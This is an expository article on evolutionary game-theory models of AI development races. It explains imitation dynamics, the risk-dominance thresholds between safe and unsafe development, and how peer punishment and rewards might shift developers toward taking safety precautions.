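# Rewards, sanctions and voluntary commitments in evolutionary models of AI races

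## AI races as evolutionary games: the background

Evolutionary models of AI races are mathematical models in which AI developers race one another and copy whichever strategy earns the most. Researchers use them to study when developers will take safety precautions voluntarily, and what would get them to do so when they otherwise wouldn't. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University in England, began this work in 2019 with Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco Santos in Lisbon and Tom Lenaerts in Brussels.

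The models start from a commercial incentive to skip safety work. Testing a system and waiting for ethics approval take time and money, so a company that skips these steps gets to market sooner. If the first to arrive takes most of the reward, a short lead may be worth far more than the tests would have cost. Skipping them also raises the chance of a disaster that wipes out the gain, but the company is certain to get the lead and may avoid the disaster. Even a developer who would happily do the safety work if everyone did may drop it when a rival pulls ahead.

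Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, reduced the AI race to a choice between SAFE, which means following the precautions and is slower and more expensive, and UNSAFE, which means skipping them. They used a model because data on the race are scarce and because the effects of a technology are hard to predict until it is well developed and widely used. That is a fair reason, but the model's numbers are illustrative and were not measured in a real race.

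The question, then, is which intervention makes SAFE the behaviour that spreads. The stress falls on "spreads", and the word comes from biology.

### A population that copies success

John Maynard Smith and George Price founded evolutionary game theory in 1973 with an analysis of contests between animals. Behaviour that leads to more offspring becomes more common, without any animal working out its best move, and a behaviour's success depends on what the other animals are doing. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes a second interpretation of the same mathematics, cultural evolution, in which successful behaviour spreads because people imitate it. The AI race models use this second interpretation, so a "mutant" is a developer trying something new and "fitness" is how much a strategy earns.

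For example, suppose there are 100 developers, each of whom always plays SAFE or always plays UNSAFE, and any two of them can meet in a race. The payoffs below are invented for illustration; those in the actual race game depend on speed, prize and risk. Each entry is the row developer's average payoff, including the effect of occasional disasters.

| | against SAFE | against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
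| SAFE | 6 | 0 |
| UNSAFE | 5 | 3 |

If all 100 play SAFE, each earns 6. If all play UNSAFE, each earns 3. The SAFE population is fairly stable, since a lone UNSAFE developer in it earns only 5 and the others have no reason to copy it. The UNSAFE population is also stable, despite its lower payoffs, because a lone SAFE developer there loses every race and earns nothing.

If a fraction x of the population is SAFE, a SAFE developer earns 6x on average and an UNSAFE one earns 5x + 3(1 − x). SAFE developers therefore earn more only when x is above three quarters. If the population starts evenly split, imitation moves it towards all developers being UNSAFE, where each earns 3, half of what each would earn if all were SAFE.

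### The imitation rule

Real imitation is noisy. Firms misjudge how well their rivals are doing, and some copy a failure. The models allow for this with a rule that works in small steps. Pick two developers at random, the first earning f₁ and the second earning f₂. The first then adopts the strategy of the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

This is the Fermi function, borrowed from statistical physics, and β is the selection strength. At β = 0, payoffs have no influence and the developer switches with probability 0.5. As β grows, the developer becomes increasingly certain to copy a better earner and ignore a worse one. In the example, with 50 developers on each side, the UNSAFE ones earn about 4 on average and the SAFE ones about 3. A SAFE developer who looks at an UNSAFE one switches with probability 0.53 if β is 0.1, and 0.74 if β is 1.

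Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, analysed this rule in a finite population, and one of their examples shows how strongly the outcome can depend on β. In the example, 20 players play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which defecting always yields a higher payoff than cooperating. If ten of them start as cooperators, the formula gives cooperation about an 11% chance of taking over when β is 0.01, and an almost zero chance when β is 0.1.

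No one knows the right β for AI companies. Because β multiplies a difference in payoff, the same value means weak selection when payoffs differ by fractions and very strong selection when they differ by tens. Han and colleagues mostly set β to 0.1 and repeated their calculations with values between 0.001 and 1.

### Rare experiments and time shares

If developers only imitate each other, a population in which everyone uses the same strategy never changes, because there is nothing else to copy. In the models, developers therefore also switch to a random strategy now and then, which is called mutation. Researchers usually assume mutation is rare enough that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears.

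Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved that when mutations are rare, an imitation process spends almost all its time in uniform populations, where everyone plays the same strategy. The modeller therefore doesn't have to track how many of the 100 developers play each strategy, and only needs the *fixation probability* for each pair of strategies, which is the chance that a single newcomer playing one converts a population playing the other.

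For a newcomer playing strategy A among N − 1 developers playing B, the Fermi rule gives it as

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−β·D(k))),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to N − 1, and D(k) adds up A's payoff advantage over B as the number of A players climbs from 1 to k. If payoffs make no difference, every term in the sum is 1 and the newcomer's chance is 1/N, or 1% among 100 developers. That is the benchmark for luck alone. In the example, with β at 0.01, a single SAFE developer takes over an UNSAFE population about 0.4% of the time, while a single UNSAFE developer takes over a SAFE one about 1.1% of the time. The UNSAFE newcomer beats the benchmark even though it earns less than its neighbours at first. It needs luck only until a quarter of the population has joined it, and after that the payoffs are on its side.

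The population therefore stays in one uniform state for a long time before flipping to another, and the fixation probabilities determine how often each flip happens. The long-run share of time it spends in each state is the *stationary distribution*. Fudenberg and Imhof showed that, for K strategies, a K-by-K table of flip probabilities is enough to calculate it. With only two strategies, the SAFE share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 1.1), or 26% with unrounded values. Raising β to 0.1 reduces it to about 0.003%.

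When a paper in this literature gives the frequency of UNSAFE as 90%, it means that the population spends 90% of the time with nearly all developers cutting corners, not that 90 developers in 100 are cutting corners at any given moment.

### Risk dominance

There is a shortcut for comparing two strategies, and most of the formulas in the race papers come from it. Write π(A,B) for what a developer playing A earns against one playing B. Then A is *risk-dominant* over B if

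π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B).

Strategy A is risk-dominant over B if it earns more than B against opponents who are half A and half B. In the example, SAFE scores 6 + 0 = 6 and UNSAFE scores 5 + 3 = 8, so UNSAFE is risk-dominant, although a population of SAFE developers earns twice as much as a population of UNSAFE ones.

Under the Fermi rule, a comparison at an even mix settles which strategy wins in the long run. The chance that A takes over from B, divided by the chance that B takes over from A, equals e^(β·D(N − 1)), where D(N − 1) is A's payoff advantage added up over every possible mix. In a large population, that total is close to N/2 times the difference between the two sides of the inequality (left minus right). For the 100 developers, the approximation gives −100 and the exact figure is −103. A negative total favours UNSAFE whatever the value of β, which is useful because nobody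 knows β. The value of β affects only how strongly UNSAFE is favoured. Traulsen and Hauert point out that this property is special to the Fermi rule. For the Moran process, an older model in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, they could establish the same link only for weak selection.

If an outside body intervenes by taking 2 from every UNSAFE developer in every race, the bottom row of the table changes from 5 and 3 to 3 and 1. SAFE still scores 6 but UNSAFE now scores 4, so SAFE becomes risk dominant. A penalty of 1 would have tied the scores. With the penalty of 2, the tipping point falls from three quarters of the population to one quarter, and at β = 0.1 the share of time the population spends at SAFE rises from 0.003% to 99.99%.

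An intervention in these models is a change to the payoff table large enough to reverse that inequality. The invented example makes the regulator's task easy, because the penalty costs nothing to impose and always hits its target, and the payoffs make SAFE the better outcome from the start. Deciding which outcome is better requires a separate comparison, of π(A,A) with π(B,B), and the two comparisons can favor different strategies.

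The race papers study three kinds of intervention. A *sanction* slows down a developer who plays UNSAFE. A rival can impose a peer sanction, which also slows the rival down, or an outside body can impose an institutional sanction. A *reward* speeds up a developer who plays SAFE, for instance through shared knowledge. A *commitment* is an agreement, made before the race, to play SAFE. It binds only if both sides join, and anyone who breaks it can be sanctioned.

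### How this differs from solving a single game

Classical game theory would instead apply the same table to a small number of players who know the payoffs, reason perfectly, and know that the others do too. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In an earlier example for AI, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) computes the Nash equilibrium of a single contest in which every team picks its level of safety once, and mentions in a footnote that a dynamic process could be used instead.

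In the invented table, both developers playing SAFE is an equilibrium, and so is both playing UNSAFE. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other, but the evolutionary calculation does. It also requires much less of the players, who need only notice who is doing well.

AI companies may not behave like the developers in these models. The standard set-up has 100 developers, any two of whom are equally likely to meet, and they decide what to do only by comparing their results. The leading AI companies are few, know each other well, and employ people to think several moves ahead, which is closer to the classical picture. But perfect reasoning about a race whose length and dangers are unknown is hardly realistic either, and firms plainly watch and copy their competitors. Imitation can also settle on behaviour that no rational player would choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia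 of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the example of strictly dominated strategies, which can survive even though each does worse than some alternative whatever the others do. It seems safest to read the results as claims about which behaviour competitive pressure favours, not as forecasts of what a particular company will do.

### The 2019 research agenda

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts proposed applying these tools to AI in January 2019, at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Honolulu. In their paper, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, they complained that very few people had modelled the race. They noted that the 2013 model left out how teams change their strategies over time and did not study incentives. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gave their project a grant.

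They also explained why they could not reuse existing models of other dangers. In climate games, each country hopes the others will pay for a target they all want, and a failure hurts everyone. In an AI race, the winner gains an advantage over the rest, and the risk, they argued, falls more on the individual developer. The claim about risk is open to doubt, since a serious AI accident could harm many people who had no part in the race, but it shaped later models.

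The agenda had three parts. The first was a baseline model with no interventions, to see which behaviour emerges and how it depends on the number of teams and the risk of disaster. The second was incentives that developers apply to each other, with or without a prior agreement. Han and colleagues imagined teams refusing to share knowledge with a rival who cuts corners, damaging its reputation so that it cannot recruit, or even launching cyberattacks against it. To make an agreement, one team would propose it and the other would accept or refuse before both raced. At first, a team that signed and cheated would always pay compensation. Later models would instead let the other teams decide whether to punish it.

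The third part was incentives from institutions, such as access to a common pool of AI knowledge, or exclusion from it. Institutions are expensive to run, so the authors wanted to know when pressure between developers would be enough without one. They were also worried about overregulation from the start. They took from earlier work on cooperation the principle that an incentive should "fit the crime", growing with the seriousness of the violation, and be a small burden on the giver compared with its effect on the receiver. They also planned to extend "first carrot, then stick", a policy under which an institution rewards cooperation while it is rare and switches to punishment once it is common.

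The plan included first results from a population of 100 teams. Some always played SAFE, some always played UNSAFE, and some played SAFE in the first round and then copied their opponent's previous move. This third strategy is the classic remedy for selfishness in repeated games, because a cheat gains once and is then punished in every later round. It did badly in the race. As the prize for winning rose from 100 to 10,000, always playing UNSAFE dominated over a wider range of disaster risks, because playing SAFE in the first round gave opponents a lead that later retaliation could not win back. The plan concluded that the threat of retaliation might not be enough, and that an intervention would have to act on the speed of development itself.

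## 2019–2020: when a race needs intervention and when it does not

The first item on the 2019 agenda was a race without interventions. Han, Pereira and colleagues described one in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (July 2019). They revised the paper as *To regulate or not*, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version (Han and colleagues, 2020).

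In the model, a race needs no intervention when competition alone leads developers to the behaviour with the highest collective payoff. If the prize is large and close, whether this happens depends almost entirely on how much faster a developer goes by skipping precautions and how likely skipping them is to end in disaster.

### The rules of the race

Two developers race to complete W steps of development. In each round, playing SAFE completes one step and playing UNSAFE completes s steps, where the speed advantage s is greater than 1. Always playing SAFE therefore takes W rounds, and always playing UNSAFE takes W/s. In the usual example, W is 100 and s is 1.5, so a developer who always plays UNSAFE finishes after about 67 rounds.

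Products sold during the race bring in an income b each round, which the two developers split in proportion to their speeds. A SAFE developer also pays a cost c for its precautions. With b = 4 and c = 1, two SAFE developers each get 2 and keep 1 after paying for safety. If only one is SAFE, the UNSAFE developer takes 60% of the income, or 2.4, and the SAFE developer gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6. Two UNSAFE developers keep 2 each. Within a single round, an UNSAFE developer therefore earns more than a SAFE one would, whatever its rival does.

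Han and colleagues also included a simple form of monitoring. With detection probability p_fo, an UNSAFE developer is found out and earns nothing in that round, and a SAFE rival collects the whole of b. The payoffs for one round are:

| | against SAFE | against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p_fo)·s·b/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 |

The last entry contains a square because the two UNSAFE developers face separate inspections. Each earns b/2 if both escape detection, and all of b if only the rival is caught.

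The first developer to complete all W steps wins a prize B, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that plays UNSAFE may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback is p_r multiplied by the share of rounds in which the developer played UNSAFE.

A high p_r is less extreme than it sounds because it covers a whole race. A p_r of 0.6 spread evenly over 67 rounds is a risk of about 1.4% per round.

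### From one round to a whole race

Han and colleagues measure a strategy's success by its average payoff per round. The prize is therefore worth B/W per round to a SAFE winner and sB/W to an UNSAFE winner, who collects the same amount in fewer rounds. Speed raises the payoff even when both developers play UNSAFE and neither gets ahead of the other.

Write r(S,U) for what a SAFE developer earns in one round against an UNSAFE one, and so on for the other three entries in the table above. The average payoffs for a whole race are then:

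| | against SAFE | against UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | B/(2W) + r(S,S) | r(S,U) |
| UNSAFE | (1 − p_r)·(sB/W + r(U,S)) | (1 − p_r)·(sB/(2W) + r(U,U)) |

A SAFE developer who meets an UNSAFE one loses the race for certain, so the top right entry contains no prize at all.

A race is *short* when B/W, the prize per round, is much larger than b, the ordinary income per round, and *long* when it is much smaller. With B = 10,000, W = 100 and b = 4, the prize is worth 100 per round, so the race is short. Han and colleagues' long race has a million steps, which makes the prize worth 0.01 per round. "Short" describes the size of the prize relative to ordinary income, so a race that took decades could still be short if the prize were big enough. In long races, ordinary income determines the outcome, and more risk-taking can sometimes raise the average payoff.

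### Two thresholds and three zones

In a short race the prize swamps the round payoffs, so the r terms can be dropped. A population of SAFE developers then earns more than a population of UNSAFE ones if B/(2W) exceeds (1 − p_r)·sB/(2W), which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The condition for imitation to select SAFE is stricter. SAFE must be risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more against an even mix of the two strategies. Adding up the rows of the table, SAFE scores B/(2W), since it wins half a prize against another SAFE developer and nothing against an UNSAFE one. UNSAFE wins a whole prize against SAFE and half a prize against UNSAFE, so it scores (1 − p_r)·3sB/(2W). SAFE comes out ahead if

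p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 divide the possible levels of risk into three zones. In the *compliance zone*, above 0.78, SAFE is the better outcome and imitation leads developers to it. In the *innovation zone*, below 0.33, the same is true of UNSAFE. In the *dilemma zone*, between the two thresholds, developers would earn more if all were SAFE, but imitation leads them to UNSAFE. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) restates these boundaries and concludes that only the dilemma zone calls for regulation.

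The width of the dilemma zone is 2/(3s), so it is widest when the speed advantage is small. At s = 1.1 it runs from 0.09 to 0.70, and at s = 3 only from 0.67 to 0.89. With a small advantage, the private incentive to go faster is still nearly at full strength, because a developer who is 10% faster takes the entire prize from a SAFE rival. But there is little collective benefit, since a population in which everyone is 10% faster gains only 10%.

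Detection hardly moves these boundaries, because a developer who is caught loses that round's income but keeps its lead. In the example with s = 1.5, the exact upper threshold is 0.775 if nobody inspects, 0.768 if inspectors catch UNSAFE developers half the time, and 0.76 if they catch every one in every round. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which a developer who is caught earns nothing for many rounds afterwards. The short-race result was exactly the same, so a regulator who can take away only ordinary income has almost no influence on a short race.

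The extended model also relaxes the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer who caused it. A SAFE rival now loses some or all of its payoff too. The short-race thresholds again do not change, because a SAFE developer racing an UNSAFE one earns only 0.6 and has very little to lose. This result addresses the concern about harm to competitors, but the payoffs do not include harm to people outside the race.

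A potentially more important omission is that UNSAFE development never lengthens the race in the model, though a scandal might damage public trust in the whole field and slow everyone down. Han and colleagues list this among the model's limitations.

### The example at three levels of risk

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, left detection out of the short race altogether, since the other parameters were enough to explain the results. With p_fo = 0 and the numbers used so far, a SAFE developer earns 50 + 1 = 51 against another SAFE developer and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer earns (150 + 2.4)(1 − p_r) against a SAFE one and (75 + 2)(1 − p_r) against another UNSAFE one. For one level of risk in each zone, that gives:

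| p_r | SAFE against SAFE | SAFE against UNSAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | UNSAFE against UNSAFE | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 0.6 | 137.2 | 69.3 | innovation |
| 0.6 | 51 | 0.6 | 61.0 | 30.8 | dilemma |
| 0.9 | 51 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | compliance |

At a risk of 0.1, imitation makes everyone UNSAFE and each developer earns 69.3 on average. Forcing them all to be SAFE would cut that to 51, a loss of about a quarter. The July 2019 version already included a warning about this, using the term over-regulation. The loss is to developers, since the average includes only their payoffs.

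At 0.6, by contrast, a lone UNSAFE developer in a SAFE population earns 61 while its neighbours earn about 51, so they copy it. Once all are UNSAFE, each earns 30.8, 40% less than the neighbours earned when they were SAFE. At the usual selection strength, β = 0.1, the population spends almost all its time at UNSAFE. Even at β = 0.001, where imitation is close to random, the UNSAFE share is 88%.

At 0.9, SAFE scores 51.6 against an even mix and UNSAFE scores 22.9, so SAFE wins in the long run, though this may take a very long time. A lone SAFE developer in an UNSAFE population scores 0.6 while the others score 7.7, and SAFE scores higher only once about 17% of the population has adopted it. At β = 0.1, a single SAFE newcomer converts the population about once in 6,600 attempts, compared with once in 100 if payoffs made no difference.

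An industry that starts out UNSAFE could therefore stay that way for a long time, even in the compliance zone. Han and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that speeding up the adoption of the right behaviour might be useful there. The case for intervention is weaker than in the dilemma zone, since safe behaviour would eventually spread through imitation anyway. But for anyone who cares about what happens in the meantime, "no intervention needed" is too strong a reading of the compliance zone.

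### Two different games inside the dilemma zone

The papers treat the dilemma zone as a single region with a single problem. The following calculation, which does not come from the papers, splits the zone in two.

A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs rank, from highest to lowest, as *temptation* (for defecting against a cooperator), *reward* (for cooperating together), *punishment* (for defecting together) and *sucker's payoff* (for cooperating against a defector). *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses these labels. Whether the baseline race is a prisoner's dilemma, contrary to the essay's title, depends on the risk.

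To see why, ignore the small round payoffs again and divide everything by B/(2W). The reward becomes 1, the sucker's payoff 0, the temptation 2s(1 − p_r) and the punishment s(1 − p_r). In the dilemma zone the reward always exceeds the punishment. The temptation exceeds the reward only if

p_r < 1 − 1/(2s).

Below that level the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and UNSAFE earns more than SAFE in every mix of the two. Above it, when the other developers are all SAFE or all UNSAFE, a developer earns most by doing the same. This makes the race a coordination game, like the invented table of 6, 0, 5 and 3 used earlier to explain risk dominance. With s = 1.5 the level is 0.67, so the dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma from 0.33 to 0.67 and a coordination game from 0.67 to 0.78.

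UNSAFE is risk-dominant at both p_r = 0.6 and p_r = 0.7, and at β = 0.1 the population spends virtually all its time in UNSAFE, so a chart of long-run frequencies would show no difference. But the two cases differ in how easily UNSAFE spreads among SAFE developers. Suppose all 100 developers are SAFE and one switches to UNSAFE. At 0.6, that developer earns more than the others from the start, and UNSAFE takes over the population about 65% of the time. At 0.7, it earns 45.7 while the others earn about 51, and UNSAFE takes over about 0.1% of the time.

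An intervention therefore has to do something different in each part. In the prisoner's dilemma, it has to change the payoffs and keep them changed. If a regulator made every developer play SAFE for a while and then withdrew, the first developer to stop playing SAFE would profit and the others would follow.

In the coordination game, a temporary intervention could be enough. At p_r = 0.7, SAFE has the higher payoff once about 81% of the population has adopted it, and a population moved past that point would tend to stay there without further enforcement. It would not stay there forever, because imitation is noisy and UNSAFE occasionally spreads from a single newcomer. The hard part is getting four-fifths of developers to switch together, since each loses out by switching early.

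### Why copying a rival's last move does not help

Han and colleagues had already found, in their research agenda, that a developer who plays SAFE first and then copies its rival's last move does badly in a race. In the baseline model, such a copier loses only narrowly. Two copiers racing each other stay SAFE and earn 51 each, the same as two always-SAFE developers.

Against an always-UNSAFE rival, the copier falls half a step behind in the first round. Both then move at 1.5 steps per round, so the gap never closes. In the example, the UNSAFE developer wins the prize because it completes its hundredth step after 66⅔ rounds, while the copier takes 67.

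A copier earns an ordinary income of 1.98 per round, compared with 0.6 for a developer that always plays SAFE, because it stops playing SAFE after the first round. But this difference is tiny next to the prize, which is worth 150 per round to the winner. The copier is therefore risk-dominant over UNSAFE when the risk is above 0.769, barely lower than the 0.775 threshold for always playing SAFE.

Simulations gave the same result. In one run from the July 2019 version, with p_r at 0.75 and β at 0.01, Han and colleagues found that the population spent 81% of its time at UNSAFE, 10% at always SAFE and 9% at copying. With p_r at 0.9, it split its time equally between always SAFE and copying. Copiers did no better than always-SAFE developers in either case. In a long race, the prize matters little and copying works much better, especially if UNSAFE behaviour is hard to detect.

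This result depends on giving the entire prize to a developer who is a third of a round ahead. Under the written rules, developers who finish at the same time share the prize, and counted in whole rounds, both of these developers finish in round 67. The formulas, however, count fractions of a round. If the two split the prize, and the copier also risked a setback for its UNSAFE rounds, copying would be risk-dominant over UNSAFE from a p_r of about 0.33, which covers the whole dilemma zone. Even then, safety would not be secure. Copiers and always-SAFE developers earn the same when they race each other, so the population could drift from copying to always SAFE, and UNSAFE developers could then exploit it.

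A near-tie in a real technology market might well leave both companies with large shares. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that these models largely assume winner-takes-all races and that AI development need not follow that pattern.

Restraint can also survive in a race with different rules. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, and a disaster ends the profits of both. Each firm earns profit continuously, depending on its capability relative to its rival's. When the firms are tied, both pausing is an equilibrium as long as their capabilities are not too far above the level that safety research can handle, but racing is also an equilibrium. Part of the contrast probably comes from reaction time, because a firm that can respond at once never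 loses the half step that makes the copier's strategy fail.

The copier's opening move matters as well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added a strategy that starts UNSAFE and then copies, which earlier models had often left out. Its race lasts the same number of rounds for both players and ends at random, so its results do not carry over directly. When the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, the most common strategy was always UNSAFE. At 60% it was the copier that opens UNSAFE, and at 90% the copier that opens SAFE. Copying can therefore spread at intermediate risk if the copier opens UNSAFE and so does not start by falling behind. This does little for safety, because two such copiers who meet will keep each other UNSAFE.

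### More competitors

The calculations so far assume two developers per race. With N developers, the lower threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, because all-SAFE and all-UNSAFE groups both split the prize N ways and differ only in how soon they reach it.

The upper threshold rises. To find it, Han and colleagues add up a developer's payoffs over every possible make-up of the group. An UNSAFE developer gets the whole prize if it is the only UNSAFE one, half if there are two, and so on down to 1/N, for a total of H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N prizes. A SAFE developer gets 1/N of a prize if everyone in the group is SAFE, and nothing otherwise. SAFE is therefore risk-dominant if

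p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

For two developers N·H_N is 3, which gives the earlier formula. For five it is about 11.4. The boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game moves too. A lone UNSAFE developer takes a prize that SAFE developers would have split N ways, so by the same reasoning as before the boundary becomes 1 − 1/(N·s). With s = 1.5 and the lower edge of the dilemma zone fixed at 0.33:

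| Developers per race | Prisoner's dilemma up to | Dilemma zone up to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Han and colleagues attribute the growth of the dilemma zone to the rising chance that a group contains at least one UNSAFE developer, who then wins. The table shows that all of this growth is in the prisoner's dilemma, while the coordination game's band narrows from 0.11 to 0.04. With ten developers, almost any level of risk above a third creates a race in which developers would start abandoning safety as soon as an intervention stopped.

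N is the number of developers who compete for the same prize, and the population stays at 100 whatever N is. The result also depends heavily on the winner taking the whole prize, since a single defector among ten developers leaves the other nine with no prize. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of this race in groups of three to five. They found no single effect of adding competitors, and the pattern differed from model to model. This doesn't contradict the formula, because language models answering prompts are not a population that evolves by imitation, but it is a reason not to read the formula as a prediction of how any particular player will respond to more competitors.

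## 2020–2021: punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

Penalties on ordinary income hardly affect a short race, so Han and colleagues turned to incentives that act on speed. In a paper released as a preprint in October 2020 and published in *PLOS ONE* in January 2021, they modelled developers who could slow down or speed up their rivals, and looked for the conditions under which this would spread safe behaviour without a regulator.

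The model adds two strategies to the baseline race, and both always play SAFE. A *punisher* slows a rival that played UNSAFE in the previous round by s_β, and slows itself by s_α to do so. A *rewarder* speeds up a rival that played SAFE in the previous round by s_β, and also slows itself by s_α. A punisher facing an UNSAFE rival therefore moves at 1 − s_α steps per round, and the rival moves at s − s_β. The effect is the same in every round, however often the rival has played UNSAFE, and a punisher always knows what its rival did in the previous round.

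The research agenda had already suggested refusing to work with a rival that cuts corners. Han and colleagues add reporting the rival's misconduct to the authorities or the media. Their examples of rewards are support, shared knowledge and staff. They note that a developer might also slow a rival just to get ahead, but they model only safe developers that respond to what a rival has done.

Real AI companies have similar options. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, reports of incidents and near misses, exchange of safety methods, and shared computing power for safety work. OpenAI's Charter goes much further, promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. In the model, that would be a reward with s_α =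 1, since the helper gives up all of its own speed.

Helping a competitor also carries a legal risk. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what the law allows.

### The punishment threshold

Suppose the cost and the effect are equal, and smaller than s. The first round is normal, because there is nothing to punish yet. The UNSAFE developer completes s steps in that round and s − s_α in each later one, so the race lasts

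r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − s_α) = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

rounds. The UNSAFE developer still wins, because both sides have lost the same amount of speed and it started out faster. But it now collects the prize over r rounds, so the prize is worth B/r per round instead of sB/W.

As before, the prize is so large that ordinary income can be ignored. A punisher then earns B/(2W) against another punisher and nothing against an UNSAFE developer. An UNSAFE developer earns (1 − p_r)·sB/(2W) against another UNSAFE one and (1 − p_r)·B/r against a punisher. The punisher is risk-dominant if

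p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

When W is large, W/r is close to s − s_α, and the threshold is about 1 − 1/(3s − 2s_α). With s = 1.5 and no sanction (s_α = 0), the threshold is about 0.78. A sanction of 0.5 lowers it to 0.71, and a sanction of 1 to 0.60.

The formula in Han and colleagues' preprint multiplies 2W by r, and the journal version appears to do the same. This must be a misprint, because the line before it leads to 2W/r, and the printed formula would put the threshold above 0.999 for any sanction. The condition is also easier to meet when r is large, not when it is small as both versions state. This agrees with the paper's conclusion that the strongest sanction works best.

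This inefficient sanction still helps because a SAFE developer racing an UNSAFE one would lose the prize anyway. At s_α = 1, the punisher stops completely, while its rival continues at half a step per round and wins after 198 rounds. The punisher gives up only its ordinary income, and its average payoff falls from 0.6 to about −1. Its rival's payoff, before allowing for setbacks, falls from 152 to 54. Han and colleagues point out that in standard models of cooperation, by contrast, punishment helps only when it lowers the punisher's payoff much less than the target's.

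The result depends on measuring success per round. A developer that wins after 198 rounds gets the same prize as one that wins after 67, so if developers cared only about their total payoff, slowing down a rival that still wins would achieve nothing. Dividing by the number of rounds is reasonable if a company could use the extra time to enter another race or if investors are impatient, but less reasonable if the prize is a lasting monopoly.

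### When the sanction stops both sides

If s_α and s_β are equal and at least as large as s, neither developer makes any progress after the first round, so nobody wins. The punisher keeps taking precautions and earns −c per round, while the UNSAFE developer earns nothing.

This is the best case for safety. When a punisher meets an UNSAFE developer, neither gets a prize, so developers win prizes only against their own type. Punishers then get B/(2W) each, and UNSAFE developers get (1 − p_r)·sB/(2W). Punishers get more when p_r > 1 − 1/s, which is the lower boundary of the dilemma zone. The condition for imitation to select punishers is now the same as the condition for safety to be the better outcome, so punishers are risk-dominant over UNSAFE throughout the zone.

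In practice, a developer might punish a rival through a legal dispute that ties up both companies. But the model has only two developers in each race. If there were a third, a punisher that stopped itself and one rival would let the third win, and the third might be UNSAFE too.

### Why punishers find it hard to get started

A punisher that is risk-dominant over UNSAFE will beat it in the long run if those are the only two strategies. But the model also includes SAFE developers who never punish, and their presence changes the outcome. The figures that follow are not in the paper but come from applying its formulas to the usual example, with s = 1.5, a risk of 0.75, no monitoring, and β = 0.01, the value used in most of its charts.

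In an UNSAFE population, each developer earns about 19. A lone punisher whose sanction has a cost and effect of 1 earns −1. Punishers earn more than the others only once they make up 35% of the population, so a single punisher takes over about once in 1,200 attempts. That is ten times as often as an ordinary SAFE developer would, but much less often than the one in 100 expected by chance alone.

Once punishers have taken over, there are no UNSAFE developers left to punish. Ordinary SAFE developers then earn exactly as much as punishers, so they can replace them by chance. They free-ride on the punishers, because they benefit from a population the punishers made safe but would not punish UNSAFE developers themselves. Once they have replaced the punishers, UNSAFE developers can invade, and the cycle begins again.

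Without any incentive, the population in this example spends 96% of its time at UNSAFE, and adding punishers reduces this to 49%. At a risk of 0.7, well above the punishers' threshold, the population spends more than 95% of its time at UNSAFE even with punishers. This is because UNSAFE invades ordinary SAFE developers more easily at that risk, and punishers take longer to invade. Being risk-dominant over UNSAFE is therefore not nearly enough to make punishers common.

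Punishment works much better if it is cheap and strong enough for the punisher to win the race. Apart from the small effect of the first round, this requires 1 − s_α > s − s_β, or

s_β − s_α > s − 1,

with s_α below 1 so that the punisher keeps moving. Suppose the cost is 0.2 and the effect 1.2. The punisher moves at 0.8 and its rival at 0.3, so a lone punisher in an UNSAFE population wins its races and earns about 82 while the others earn 19. It takes over nearly half the time, and the long-run share of UNSAFE falls to 0.2%. (A sanction this efficient also spreads at low risk, where it can do harm.)

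But this sanction reduces the punisher's speed by a fifth and its rival's by four fifths. Han and colleagues offer no evidence on how much a report to the press or a refusal to collaborate would slow a real company.

### The reward threshold

A rewarder helps only SAFE rivals. Against an UNSAFE developer, it behaves like an ordinary SAFE developer and loses. Its advantage comes when it meets another rewarder, because each gives up s_α and receives s_β. Both then move at a speed of 1 + s_β − s_α and share the prize, so each receives B(1 + s_β − s_α)/(2W).

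An UNSAFE developer earns the same as in the baseline race, (1 − p_r)·3sB/(2W) over the two kinds of opponent. The rewarder is therefore risk-dominant over UNSAFE if

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

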